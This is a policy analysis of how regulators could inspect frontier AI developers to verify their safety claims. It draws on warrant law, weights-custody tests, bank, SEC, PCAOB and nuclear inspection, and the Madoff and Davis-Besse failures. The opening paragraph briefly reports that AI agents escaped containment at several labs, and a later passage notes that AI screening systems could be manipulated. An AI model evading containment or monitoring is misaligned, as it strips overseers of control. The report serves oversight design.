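The government's best argument for warrantless inspection is the danger of frontier AI. Three states have already passed laws about catastrophic risk from AI, and LawAI (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents that summer. The industry's newness does not rule out warrantless inspection. When the Supreme Court upheld warrantless mine inspections in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), it said that a test based only on how long an industry had been regulated would be absurd, because it would exempt new and hazardous industries such as nuclear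 power.

*New York v. Burger* also suggests that the regulation need not be very heavy. New York required junkyard owners to register, pay a fee and keep a record of vehicles and parts, with penalties for breaking the rules. Justice Brennan objected in his dissent that the majority had found pervasive regulation "in the barest of administrative schemes". New York and Illinois already require large AI developers to register, and a federal statute could easily require more of them.

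Developers would rely on *Patel*, where the Court conceded that criminals can misuse hotels, as they can almost any business, but said hotels are not intrinsically dangerous. A developer can say the same of a general-purpose model that people mostly use to write code and email. It can also point out that software companies have no history of licensing or inspection like that of the nuclear industry, which had worked under federal licences for decades by 1981, or the car junkyard, which was a new branch of a trade that New York had inspected for at least 140 years.

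Lower courts have turned these ideas into a list of factors. In *Johnson v. Smith* (2024), the Tenth Circuit told a trial court to decide whether a Kansas kennel business was closely regulated. The Animal Legal & Historical Center's summary of the factors includes the history of warrantless inspection, the extent of the rules, whether other jurisdictions have similar schemes, and the potential threat. The potential threat supports treating frontier AI as closely regulated, but the inspection history and limited rules weigh against it. Three states have similar disclosure laws, but none provides for warrantless inspection. The law firm Akerman calls Illinois's act, the most demanding of the three, "intentionally modest".

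Some lower courts read the exception generously. In November 2025, the First Circuit used it to uphold continuous GPS tracking of Maine lobster boats, in the case that reached the Supreme Court as *Frank Thompson, Petitioner v. Carl Wilson* (2026). In July, the fisherman's lawyers were still asking the justices to take the case (Garrison, Gilliam and colleagues, 2026, *Petitioner's Reply Brief*). Even in an industry that qualifies, a loosely written statute can fail the third condition. According to the Pacific Legal Foundation's *Court rules cannabis inspections violated Fourth Amendment*, a court struck down an inspection scheme for cannabis businesses because it gave officers too much discretion. The foundation, which litigates against such inspections, complains that courts usually allow them.

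Frontier AI would probably not qualify for an exception to the warrant requirement under current state laws. It might under a federal statute with licensing, detailed security standards and regular inspections, but Congress would have no reason to enact all that if it wanted only accurate disclosures.

### Providing for warrants in the statute

Congress can avoid the question of whether inspectors may enter without a warrant by writing administrative warrants into the law. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970, for example, lets a judge issue a warrant to inspect a drug manufacturer if the agency shows that a valid public interest in enforcing the act justifies the inspection. The agency does not need to suspect a violation.

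A statute for AI developers could work in much the same way. Inspectors would show their credentials and ask to enter, and most companies would probably agree. If one refused, or if the administrator had reason to expect tampering, a magistrate judge could issue a warrant *ex parte*. The warrant would list the sites, systems and types of record that inspectors may examine and let them speak to staff in private. Only a company that defied the warrant would face penalties.

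The application would have to show that the administrator chose the developer on neutral grounds. Workplace inspectors pick from a huge number of firms, but there are so few frontier developers that an agency could visit every one each year and draw the dates by lot. This would also make it harder for an administration to send inspectors to a company in retaliation for criticizing the president.

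Delay is a bigger problem for digital evidence than for wiring. Under *Patel*, an officer who fears tampering may guard a hotel register until a hearing, but an administrator at an AI company could delete a log from another city while officers guarded the server room. The statute could require a hash of each important log as soon as inspectors arrive. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The company could then argue its objections in court without showing the inspectors the log's contents. If it lost, the inspectors could use the hash to confirm that the log hadn't changed since they arrived. The hash wouldn't reveal changes made before the visit.

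Administrative warrants are for checking compliance, and courts may refuse them to agencies that are looking for crimes. In May 2025 a federal court in Texas refused one for an immigration raid on a workplace, according to Inside Privacy's *US District Court for the Southern District of Texas Denies Use of Administrative Inspection Warrant*. An AI administrator that already suspects a researcher of criminally falsifying a test should therefore refer the case to prosecutors, who can seek an ordinary search warrant.

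### What there is to inspect at a developer

Much of the evidence is held outside the developer's headquarters. Anthropic, for example, runs its models partly on machines owned by Amazon and Google. A statute that covers only "the developer's premises" would give inspectors access to offices but not to those machines, so it should also cover cloud providers and systems that the developer controls remotely.

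The most obvious thing to inspect on a visit is the security of the model's weights, since a thief who copies them has the model. An inspector can look at where the company keeps the weights, who has permission to read them, and what happens when someone tries to move them. She can check the access logs to see who has actually read or moved the weights, and should also find out who can edit those logs.

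It is useful to examine training and evaluation records where they were made, because the evaluation system may list every run, including those that staff cancelled or never wrote up. To check that the developer tested the version it released, the inspector can compare the hash of the tested weights with the hash of the weights customers use, though a mismatch may have an innocent explanation.

Records of computing use can expose a large training run that a company never declared. An inspector would compare records from the job scheduler, the program that assigns work to chips, with power readings and cloud bills. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes limiting data-centre inspections to the largest clusters, and perhaps to randomly chosen chips or racks, to protect trade secrets. Those inspectors would check whether anyone had tampered with remote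 monitoring equipment. Such inspections would do little to verify a safety report, for which the software records matter more.

Developers often use a model internally before they release it. An inspector can see which teams are using it, what their AI agents have permission to do, and whether anyone reads the alerts from the monitoring system. She can then separately question the people who approve releases about what they read before they signed, and pursue any differences between their accounts.

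### Visits, remote access and resident inspectors

An administrator could examine all this in four ways. The staffing figures are rough guesses for an agency that covers ten developers, because no US agency yet inspects frontier developers under a disclosure law.

| Method | Staff needed | What it is good at finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled visit, once a year | 4 people for 3 weeks per developer, including preparation | Weak procedures, missing records, confused responsibilities | The company can prepare |
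| Unannounced visit, once a year | The same, plus lawyers to obtain warrants | Everyday practice; controls that exist only on paper | Key staff may be away; covers only a few days |
| Read-only remote access | A few engineers for all ten developers, plus secure systems | Changes over time, such as a sudden rise in access to weights | Shows only what the developer's systems record |
| Resident inspector | 2 people per developer, full-time | Informal practice, early warnings, unreported incidents | Expensive; inspectors may grow too close to the company |

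On these guesses, annual visits to all ten companies would take two to three staff-years, and resident inspectors would take 20. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates periodic and surprise inspections of data centres as deployable now, but notes that they are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

Scheduling a visit helps ensure that the right engineers are there, and it can prompt the company to fix problems such as weak access controls beforehand. But the administrator is checking whether a published statement was true when the company made it, and notice gives the company time to hide that it wasn't. An annual scheduled visit with an occasional unannounced one would be a sensible start.

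Remote access is cheaper than a resident inspector and covers the whole year. Automated review could make it less intrusive. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which concerns an international agreement to restrict research, suggests that an AI system could screen a company's code, experiment logs and documents and report only possible violations to human inspectors. It acknowledges that outsiders would struggle to verify that the screening happened every time, and that the screening system could be manipulated. A remote connection would also give hackers a new way in. The legal status of remote access is uncertain, as the lobster-boat case shows, and a warrant for one visit would not cover a permanent data feed.

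Nuclear plants and large banks already have resident inspectors, and the SAFE AI Act, a federal bill, would place embedded evaluators at AI developers. A resident inspector learns whom to ask and notices when a team stops attending safety meetings. The expense would be easier to justify at the two or three companies with the most dangerous models than at all ten companies.

### Checking who can copy the weights

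Suppose a developer's safety framework includes the sentence, "Only the 12 members of our Weights Custody Team can copy the model's weights." An inspector arrives unannounced with a warrant to check that claim.

An inspector first has to find every copy of a model's weights. Besides the version that serves customers, there may be backups, snapshots saved during training, and compressed versions that researchers use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping weights in a small number of monitored locations that are secured against insiders. This makes a company much easier to inspect, because otherwise the inspector may never know whether she has found every copy.

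She then asks an engineer to display the permissions from the live system, since a spreadsheet from the compliance office may be out of date. The screen shows the 12 names and also a group called "inference on-call", whose 85 members repair the servers that run the model. The company explains that these engineers are allowed to load the weights onto a server but not to copy them elsewhere. This could be true, but an engineer with full control of a server can often copy whatever is on it, and the sentence in the framework was about who *can* copy the weights.

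To settle the point, the inspector has the company put a harmless dummy file in the same storage area as the weights, with the same protections. An on-call engineer then tries to copy it to another machine. If the copy succeeds, the sentence is false, and the inspector also learns whether anyone on the security team received an alert. The statute or the warrant should expressly allow such tests, because a company could otherwise argue that the power to inspect only permits looking.

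If the copy fails, she still has to check for other ways to get access. Automated programs have their own accounts, and a password for one may be in a shared folder. Some administrators may be able to add themselves to the list of 12, and employees of the cloud provider might have access too. She checks the past 90 days of logs for copying by anyone outside the team, and compares them with records of outgoing network traffic, where a transfer of hundreds of gigabytes is hard to miss. She also asks an on-call engineer, in private, what he does when a server fails at two in the morning and nobody from the custody team answers the phone.

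With two weeks' notice, the company could have removed the 85 engineers from the group before the inspection, and the dummy copy would have failed. The system's change history might still have shown the change, if the company kept one and the inspector thought to look.

Even an unannounced inspection in which every attempt fails can't rule out a route that nobody thought to test.

### Which claims inspection can check

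In the sentence about the weights, the company is in effect making a process claim, that it restricts access as its procedures require. Inspection is most useful for claims like this, because a subpoena can produce the access policy and even the logs, but someone has to test the access controls on site to see whether they work.

If the developer's records are in good order, a subpoena for the logs is a cheaper way to check most of what an on-site visit could check about its reported results. A visit may also let inspectors see runs that the developer left out of its reply to the subpoena.

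Inspection can help most with checking claims that a disclosure is complete, since the agency often doesn't know what is missing. An engineer may mention "the thing in March" without realizing that the company never reported it. A resident inspector would be more likely to hear such a remark than one who visits once a year.

An on-site visit reveals little about whether capability claims are true. An inspector might see staff using a model for work that the published report says it cannot do, which would be strong evidence that the report is wrong. Otherwise, like an investigator with a subpoena, she learns only what the developer's own testers found.

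## How bank, securities and audit regulators check self-reports

Banks, investment advisers and public companies report on their own condition, and US regulators have spent decades checking what they report. Government examiners check banks and advisers directly. Public companies hire private auditors, and a public body inspects the auditors. These checks are routine, so a visit doesn't imply that anyone suspects wrongdoing.

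### Bank examiners and loan files

US banks file a Call Report every quarter, a long set of figures on their loans, deposits, capital and losses. Federal law lets examiners thoroughly inspect a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, all without a subpoena. Banks rarely refuse, because regulators can take away the charter and deposit insurance they depend on.

Examiners must carry out a full on-site examination of each bank at least every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. In 2018 Congress raised the size limit for the longer cycle from $1 billion to $3 billion in assets. Examination is continuous at the largest banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, assigns full-time teams to them, and many of these examiners have had desks inside the bank.

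Examiners rely mainly on sampling. Suppose a bank reports that 2 percent of its commercial loans are in trouble. Examiners pick 100 of the loans that the bank calls sound, favouring large and risky ones, and read each file, which should contain the borrower's accounts, an appraisal of the collateral and the payment record. They grade each loan on the federal bank regulators' shared scale, which runs from "pass" to "loss", and compare their grades with the bank's. If they downgrade 12 of the 100, they have good reason to doubt the 2 percent figure and will probably look at more files. The bank may then have to set aside more money for losses and correct its Call Report.

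An AI administrator could check a claimed test result in the same way. An examiner could draw 200 of the model's answers from the logs of the invented Pathogen Laboratory Test, regrade them, and see whether the results support the published 41 percent.

Banking law also partly solves the problem of privileged documents by letting a bank show its regulator a lawyer's memo without losing the right to withhold it from everyone else. Congress could give AI developers the same protection, which would remove one of their better reasons for keeping safety reviews from an examiner.

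Bank examination results are kept secret, which suits AI disclosures less well. A bank may not publish its supervisory rating or the examiners' criticisms, mainly because a bad report could start a run. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings. The public learned the number only when the Federal Reserve published its own review the next month. A bad finding about a language model doesn't carry the risk of a run, and disclosure laws are meant to inform outsiders. An administrator should keep details of a security hole private, but it would be hard to justify hiding a finding that a published safety statement was false.

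Examiners stationed inside a company do not always follow up on what they hear. In 2010, OCC examiners raised with Wells Fargo some 700 internal complaints about employees gaming their sales targets. The OCC's 2017 review of its own conduct found no evidence that the examiners had investigated the cause. The bank later estimated that its staff might have opened as many as 3.5 million accounts without customers' permission, and the OCC did not fine it until 2016. The resident inspectors proposed for AI developers could fail in the same way, by noting a problem and accepting the company's assurance that it was dealing with it.

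### Securities examinations without a subpoena

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examines investment advisers, who manage other people's money, and broker-dealers, who trade securities. Its right to examine them comes with registration. Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, a registered adviser's records are open at any time to "reasonable periodic, special, or other examinations" by SEC staff. Examiners can therefore request records by letter, where other investigators would need a subpoena. An adviser who refuses breaks the law, and the SEC can seek a penalty or revoke the registration. The registration rules for AI developers in New York and Illinois don't give regulators a right to examine the developers.

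The SEC published a handbook on its examinations in October 2026, and National Law Review's *The SEC's New Exam Handbook* (2026) describes it. Staff choose firms by risk, using tips, past examinations, changes in key personnel and access to client money. Before making contact, they usually read the firm's filings and website so they know what it has claimed. Most examinations begin with a call to the chief compliance officer and a written request for records. The SEC expects firms to have records available within 24 hours in most circumstances, though staff usually allow two weeks for the initial request. Examiners interview employees and may tour the offices. The firm then gets a letter that closes the matter or lists deficiencies to correct, normally within 180 days after staff finish on-site work or receive the last document.

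Examinations are far quicker than contested subpoenas, but their coverage is limited. According to the SEC's *FY 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* (2025), the agency examined 14 percent of investment advisers in fiscal 2024 and expected to examine 12 percent in 2025 and 11 percent in 2026. At 11 percent a year, an average adviser would wait about nine years between examinations. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *The Inspector General’s Statement on the SEC’s Management and Performance Challenges* (2025) reports that the SEC oversees about 15,900 advisers and lost 17.8 percent of its staff in fiscal 2025. The agency's latest budget request would cut funding for the examinations division again, to $468.5 million, according to Holland & Knight's *SEC Asks Congress for 11% Budget Cut* (2026).

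Even the 11 percent may overstate how much checking goes on. In *SEC Enforcement Trends for Investment Advisers*, Boujoukos, Gibson and colleagues (2026) expect more examinations by correspondence, in which staff look only at specific issues and never visit. The SEC counts these the same as full visits. The SEC Office of Inspector General had already found that planning for broker-dealer examinations focused too much on numerical targets, which may have drawn attention away from risk. With perhaps ten frontier developers to cover, an AI administrator could easily report that it had examined all of them. Congress would learn more by asking what the examiners checked and what they checked it against.

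### The Madoff examinations

Bernard Madoff ran a respected broker-dealer in New York and an investment business that claimed to trade shares in large US companies. He wasn't buying the shares, and he paid older clients with newer clients' money until he confessed in December 2008. At that point, his clients' statements showed a total of about $65 billion.

The SEC examined Bernard Madoff three times, investigated him twice, and received six substantive complaints about him from 1992 onward, but failed to uncover his Ponzi scheme. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme*, completed in August 2009, found no evidence that financial or other improper ties to the Madoff family had influenced the examiners' or investigators' work. The staff were often inexperienced, and they repeatedly asked Madoff himself for the evidence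 they needed to check his conduct.

The examiners needed independent records from the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which holds shares centrally for US brokers. In 1992 they wanted DTC's records but got copies from Madoff instead of from DTC. In a later examination, staff drafted a letter asking the brokers' self-regulatory body for its trading data, but never sent it because they thought the reply would take too long to review. When investigators questioned Madoff under oath in May 2006, he gave them his DTC account number, but they never obtained the account's holdings. He later told the Inspector General that he had expected them to call DTC on Monday and discover the fraud.

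A single figure from the Depository Trust Company (DTC) would have been enough to expose Madoff's fraud. On 31 January 2005, one client fund's account supposedly held about $2.5 billion of shares in the largest US companies, but Madoff's account at DTC held less than $18 million of those shares.

In the Madoff case, the SEC had the legal authority to demand records without a subpoena, visit the office and take sworn testimony, and it used all of these powers. An administrator who demands a developer's test logs and compares them only with the developer's own summary would repeat the SEC's mistake. She would catch a careless company whose documents disagree, but a dishonest one can make them agree, as Madoff's staff did by forging Depository Trust Company reports.

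Outside records have limits too, because a third party can be careless or complicit, and its records may not cover the disputed fact. For example, DTC's records could show that the shares weren't there, but not whether Madoff's advice was good.

### Private auditors and their public inspector

Madoff's auditor, David Friehling, ran a tiny firm and approved the accounts for years. He pleaded guilty in 2009 and admitted that he hadn't carried out real audits. He had avoided review by other accountants because he told his professional body that he did no audits. Federal inspectors didn't check his work either, because at the time they covered only firms that audited public companies.

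Congress had created that system in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. A public company must choose and pay a private firm to audit its annual accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation under SEC supervision, registers those firms and inspects their work to check whether they audited properly.

Auditors check a company's ledger against other evidence. They confirm cash balances with the bank, ask credit customers what they owe, and send people to warehouses to count stock. PCAOB inspectors then select some of an audit firm's audits, read the working papers and interview the audit team. Each year they inspect firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and they inspect smaller firms every three years, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025).

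Part I.A of the inspection report contains the most serious findings. It lists audits in which the inspectors concluded that the firm gave its opinion without enough evidence, though the accounts themselves may still be right. Across all inspected firms, the PCAOB found such deficiencies in 46 percent of the audits it reviewed in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024, even though the auditors were licensed professionals who knew that an inspector might read their files.

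The latest results look much better, at least for the largest firms. Flook's *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (2026) reports a combined rate of 8 percent for the four largest firms in 2025, down from 20 percent in 2024 and 26 percent in 2023. Deloitte and Ernst & Young each had 5 percent, PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) 9 and KPMG 13. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had 34 and 33 percent. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports a failure rate of 66 percent in 2025 for audits of brokerage firms, down from more than 75 percent. Congress added these audits to the PCAOB's remit after the Madoff case.

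It isn't clear how much of the improvement is real. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates a 1 in 14,000 chance that random variation explains the fall in the Big Four's failure rate from 2024 to 2025. The audits, the inspection method or the regulator's attitude could have changed. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* describes both the board and its inspection programme as "mostly reconstituted". Inspectors also don't draw a random sample, and the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* warns that results may not be comparable between years. If inspectors picked easier audits in 2025, the rate would have dropped without any auditor improving. However, BDO and Grant Thornton still failed a third of the time in the same inspection year, which is weak evidence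 that inspectors didn't go easy on everyone.

The PCAOB is legally intact but politically weak. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the rule that protected its members from dismissal but left the board in place. The House voted in 2025 to abolish it and move its duties to the SEC, but the provision did not survive in the Senate. Canadian Accountant reports that the PCAOB has since lost 9 percent of its budget and about 5 percent of its staff, and that its chair left in July 2025 at the apparent request of the SEC's chairman. The SEC approves the PCAOB's budget and appoints its members, so a government that dislikes inspection can weaken the board without changing the law.

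Publication gives the PCAOB some leverage over audit firms. It publishes its findings on individual audits, without naming the audited companies, but keeps its criticisms of a firm's internal quality controls private for 12 months. It then publishes those criticisms only if the firm hasn't fixed the problems, as it did for one firm in March 2026. An AI administrator could treat weaknesses in a developer's security the same way, though 12 months is a long time to leave a model's weights exposed.

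Illinois's audit requirement copies only the first tier, because no public body will have the job of inspecting the auditors' work. Several federal bills would license private verifiers, called independent verification organizations, which raises the same question of who checks them. The second tier seems to matter a good deal, since inspectors faulted more than a third of the audits they chose to inspect in 2024, even though auditing is an old profession with exams, licences and detailed rules. A new profession of AI auditors would probably not do better at first.

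### The dispute over Chinese audit firms

The 2002 law applies to any firm that audits a company listed in the United States, wherever the firm is. For more than a decade, Chinese authorities refused to let PCAOB inspectors examine firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, citing state secrecy and national sovereignty. Chinese companies continued to sell shares in New York. A 2013 agreement let the PCAOB request documents for its enforcement cases but did not allow regular inspections of the firms.

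In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that employees had fabricated about $300 million of sales. That December Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. The act penalized the companies that used these auditors by taking away US trading, which both the companies and the Chinese government wanted to keep.

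The PCAOB formally declared in December 2021 that it could not inspect firms in mainland China or Hong Kong. In August 2022 it signed an agreement with Chinese authorities that let it choose the firms and audits itself, see complete working papers and interview staff. Inspectors could view some sensitive data but not copy it. More than 30 PCAOB staff worked in Hong Kong from September to November, and on 15 December the board announced that it had obtained full access for the first time. Two weeks later Congress cut the grace period from three years to two.

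The PCAOB published its first findings in May 2023. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits they reviewed: all four at KPMG Huazhen, on the mainland, and three of four at PwC's Hong Kong firm. Investors had relied for years on audits that no American inspector could check. Eight audits are a very small sample, though, and the board said that high deficiency rates are common when it inspects a country's firms for the first time.

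Years of requests had failed, but the inspectors were in Hong Kong within two years of the act. Other pressures may have helped, including Chinese companies' need for foreign capital, but the timing makes the delisting threat by far the most plausible cause. In an AI law, a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation is unlikely to sway a developer with billions in revenue and something to hide, whereas suspending its right to sell a model in the United States probably would.

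But the threat of delisting was a response to US courts being unable to reach files held in China. US courts can enforce a demand against a developer in San Francisco, so a threat on that scale would be most useful against a foreign developer, or a US one that keeps its records abroad. The threat also has to be believable, and a company may reasonably doubt that officials would ever cut it off if the government depends on its models for defence work.

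### Where AI claims differ from accounts

Financial checking works partly because it has agreed standards, which AI developers' claims mostly lack. US accounting rules define revenue, and auditing standards set out what evidence an auditor needs before accepting a figure. When the PCAOB faults an audit, it can point to the requirement that the auditor missed. No comparable rule sets how many hours of elicitation a developer must attempt before claiming that a model "cannot materially help a novice make a biological weapon". One auditor might accept a week of prompting, while another might insist on further training of the model and a trial with human volunteers. Both could defend their choice, so an inspector would struggle to call either deficient.

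The other is a counterparty, someone on the far side of a transaction who keeps separate records. Every dollar in a bank account appears in the bank's books as well as the company's. When a developer runs a test on its own model, on its own computers, nobody else need have any record of it. Some AI claims do leave traces elsewhere:

| Claim | Who else may hold a record | What that record leaves open |
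|---|---|---|
| "We trained this model with less than 10^26 operations" | The cloud provider that rented out the chips | Training on chips that the developer owns |
| "An outside group tested the model before release" | The outside group | Whether it tested the version that customers got |
| "No reportable incident occurred" | Victims, customers, cloud providers | Incidents that nobody outside noticed |
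| "The model scored 41 percent" | Usually nobody | Almost everything, unless someone repeats the test |
| "The model cannot help a novice" | Nobody | The claim itself |

An administrator should use the outside records in the first three rows, and a statute should let her demand them directly from cloud providers and evaluators. Hugging Face, for instance, could keep its own evidence of the July breach, regardless of what OpenAI wrote about it. For the last two rows, running the model is the nearest equivalent to calling DTC.

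Standards may come with time. Accounting rules took decades and several scandals to settle, and a regulator that examined ten developers a year would start to build a shared idea of adequate testing. Counterparties are harder to create because a capability, unlike a transaction, has no second party. A developer could have outside evaluators run its most important tests from the start, which would at least give someone else a copy of the results.

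## How nuclear regulators check self-reports

Nuclear regulators check self-reports by inspecting sites and taking their own measurements, because no bank or supplier keeps an independent record of whether a reactor vessel is sound or a government is secretly enriching uranium. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects commercial reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries are not turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. Both start with what the operator or government has told them.

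### Inspectors at every plant

Since the late 1970s the NRC has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, and each plant now has at least two. They visit the control room, read the operators' logbooks and watch staff run the equipment.

The inspectors' access comes from section 50.70 of the federal nuclear regulations, which FindLaw reproduces. The operator must give them a free private office on site. It must also give them "immediate unfettered access", equal to a regular employee's, once they have shown identification and met the security and radiation rules. Employees may not tell colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. Without this rule, a phone call from the front gate could warn staff of a surprise visit. A message on the company chat could do the same at an AI developer.

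Resident inspectors do not need a warrant. A commenter on the access rule objected that it allowed the kind of search the Supreme Court had struck down in *Barlow's*, and the NRC replied that licence holders had consented to inspection in advance. Frontier developers hold no such licence and have not consented to inspection in this way.

An inspector who spends years at one plant may become too friendly with its staff. The NRC therefore limits a posting to seven years, according to its *Resident Inspector Program* (2022). Inspectors must disclose any existing relationship with plant staff, and the agency discourages them from joining social activities that involve plant employees.

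### The duty to be complete and accurate

Section 50.9, the NRC's *Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987), requires the information operators give the agency and the records they must keep to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". Unlike the three state AI laws, it has no exception for false statements made reasonably and in good faith, so an operator can violate it through an honest mistake. A similar rule for AI could cover a developer's unpublished test logs as well as its public reports.

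The second half of section 50.9 is weaker. An operator must notify the NRC within two working days of identifying information as having significant implications for public safety, but it violates this duty only if it recognized the significance and failed to report it. An operator that never works out what a warning sign means has no duty to report it under this clause, though other NRC rules require reports of specified events.

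### Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio came close to a serious accident in 2002, despite the accuracy rule and the inspectors on site. The reactor's cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. If the water leaks onto the outside of the reactor vessel, it leaves acid deposits that can eat through carbon steel.

Engineers knew that leaks could corrode a reactor vessel's head (its lid), but in 1993 the industry concluded that severe corrosion was unlikely because someone would notice the leaks first. The NRC agreed, according to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*.

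In 2001, after another plant found dangerous cracks in the nozzles that pass through its vessel head, the NRC asked operators what they knew about their own nozzles. It wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect them by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for its next refuelling shutdown. It assured the NRC that it had inspected the head properly during earlier shutdowns. But hardened boric acid had hidden parts of the head from view, and the company had videotapes that showed this. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but agreed to let it run until mid-February 2002.

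On 5 March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle at Davis-Besse found a hole in the reactor vessel head. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, an Energy Department summary, puts the hole's area at 20 to 30 square inches and attributes its discovery to chance. Acid had eaten through 6.63 inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless steel liner that was not designed to contain the reactor's pressure.

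The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found that the resident inspectors knew about boric acid on the vessel head and about air filters that kept clogging with it (GAO, 2004). They didn't realize how serious these signs were, so they did not fully report them to NRC specialists who might have recognized the danger. NRC staff told GAO that the agency would not have acted immediately even if the specialists had been fully informed, because it considered Davis-Besse a good performer.

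The NRC's own review, the *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, concluded that the event was preventable. The task force blamed the NRC, the plant and the industry for failing to follow up on experience with similar leaks elsewhere. It also blamed the plant for not giving safety problems enough attention, and the NRC for failing to combine the information it already had. The task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*.

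If regulators had caught FirstEnergy's false assurances, the plant would have closed about six weeks sooner, at the end of December instead of mid-February. But the leak had gone on for years, and an inspector who understood what the clogged filters meant might have prevented most of the damage.

The plant stayed shut for two years before the NRC allowed it to restart, which cost FirstEnergy roughly $600 million in repairs and replacement power. In 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million, its largest up to then. The next year the company admitted that employees had knowingly misled the agency, and agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. Juries convicted two people of deceiving the NRC, and both received probation. The NRC also reviewed 20 independent assessments of the plant, and was not satisfied until 2009 that FirstEnergy had fixed the organizational problems behind the incident.

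Even added together, the fines were small beside the cost of the shutdown.

### Fewer inspection hours since 2026

The NRC also sets a baseline programme of inspections for every plant, and resident inspectors and visiting specialists share the work. In 2000 this took about 2,165 hours a year at each site. By early 2026 it took about 2,012 hours at a typical two-reactor site, roughly what one person works in a year.

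The NRC staff's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) proposed cutting baseline inspections by 38 percent, to 1,245 hours. The commissioners approved the plan on 25 March with some changes. The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) moved a 175-hour engineering inspection from every year to every three years, a deeper cut than the staff had asked for. But the commissioners kept a team inspection of how plants find and fix their own problems, which the staff had wanted to abolish, though with a smaller team that visits every three years. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) still gives the overall reduction as 38 percent. The agency is keeping two resident inspectors at each plant.

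The staff had decent evidence for a cut. Emergency reactor shutdowns have been about half as frequent since 2020 as in the programme's first five years, and events that could have led to a serious accident have fallen by about 60 percent since 2000. Some inspections also found very little. Over ten years, inspectors made 972 findings about how plants handle their own problems. Only 12 were rated "White", one step above the lowest grade of safety significance, and none of those came from the large team visits. Residents and regional inspectors were more likely to catch significant problems in their daily work and follow-up checks. This is a good argument for having resident inspectors at AI developers too.

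But the staff also warned that the agency might miss hidden faults and take longer to spot early signs of decline. Davis-Besse's fault stayed hidden and grew slowly for years, and the new programme reduces the hours for reviewing boric acid corrosion. *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (Nilsen, 2026) quotes an NRC employee as saying, "We have found stuff the plants did not find."

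One of the cuts affects how the NRC checks self-reports. Plants report performance figures to the NRC, such as how often their reactors shut down unexpectedly, and inspectors have verified them under a separate procedure. The NRC is merging that procedure into other inspections because inspectors found very few violations. Operators may simply report honestly, or they may have been careful because they knew someone would check. If they were careful for that reason, violations could increase once inspectors check less.

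The NRC is also giving up a test it runs itself. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress required it to stage mock terrorist assaults on plants every three years. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that operators will run the drills themselves by 2028 while the NRC observes. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) argues that this weakens the inspections. The criticism is reasonable, because an operator that designs its own mock attack can avoid the one it fears most. An AI developer has the same freedom if an official watches its safety tests but doesn't choose them.

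The NRC's savings on oversight are modest. Its chairman told senators that the agency had cut around $9 million and 40 full-time posts from oversight, according to EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*.

### Counting nuclear material

The IAEA inspects on behalf of other countries, which want to know whether a government is secretly building a bomb. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and they declare their nuclear material to the agency.

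Inspectors count fuel rods, weigh containers and send samples to laboratories. They put seals on stores and install cameras, so that on the next visit they can tell whether anyone has moved anything. Nuclear Engineering International describes the basic method as accountancy, in which inspectors make independent measurements to check the declared quantities. The sum is simple:

Unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

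If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships 180, it should have 520 left. If inspectors measure 519, one kilogram is unaccounted for. The gap may be plutonium stuck in the pipes or a measurement error, so inspectors compare it with the error they would normally expect. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb.

Inspectors do not have to measure everything. Iraq's agreement with the IAEA, *INFCIRC/172*, provides for random sampling and concentrates checks on the stages of production closest to weapons material.

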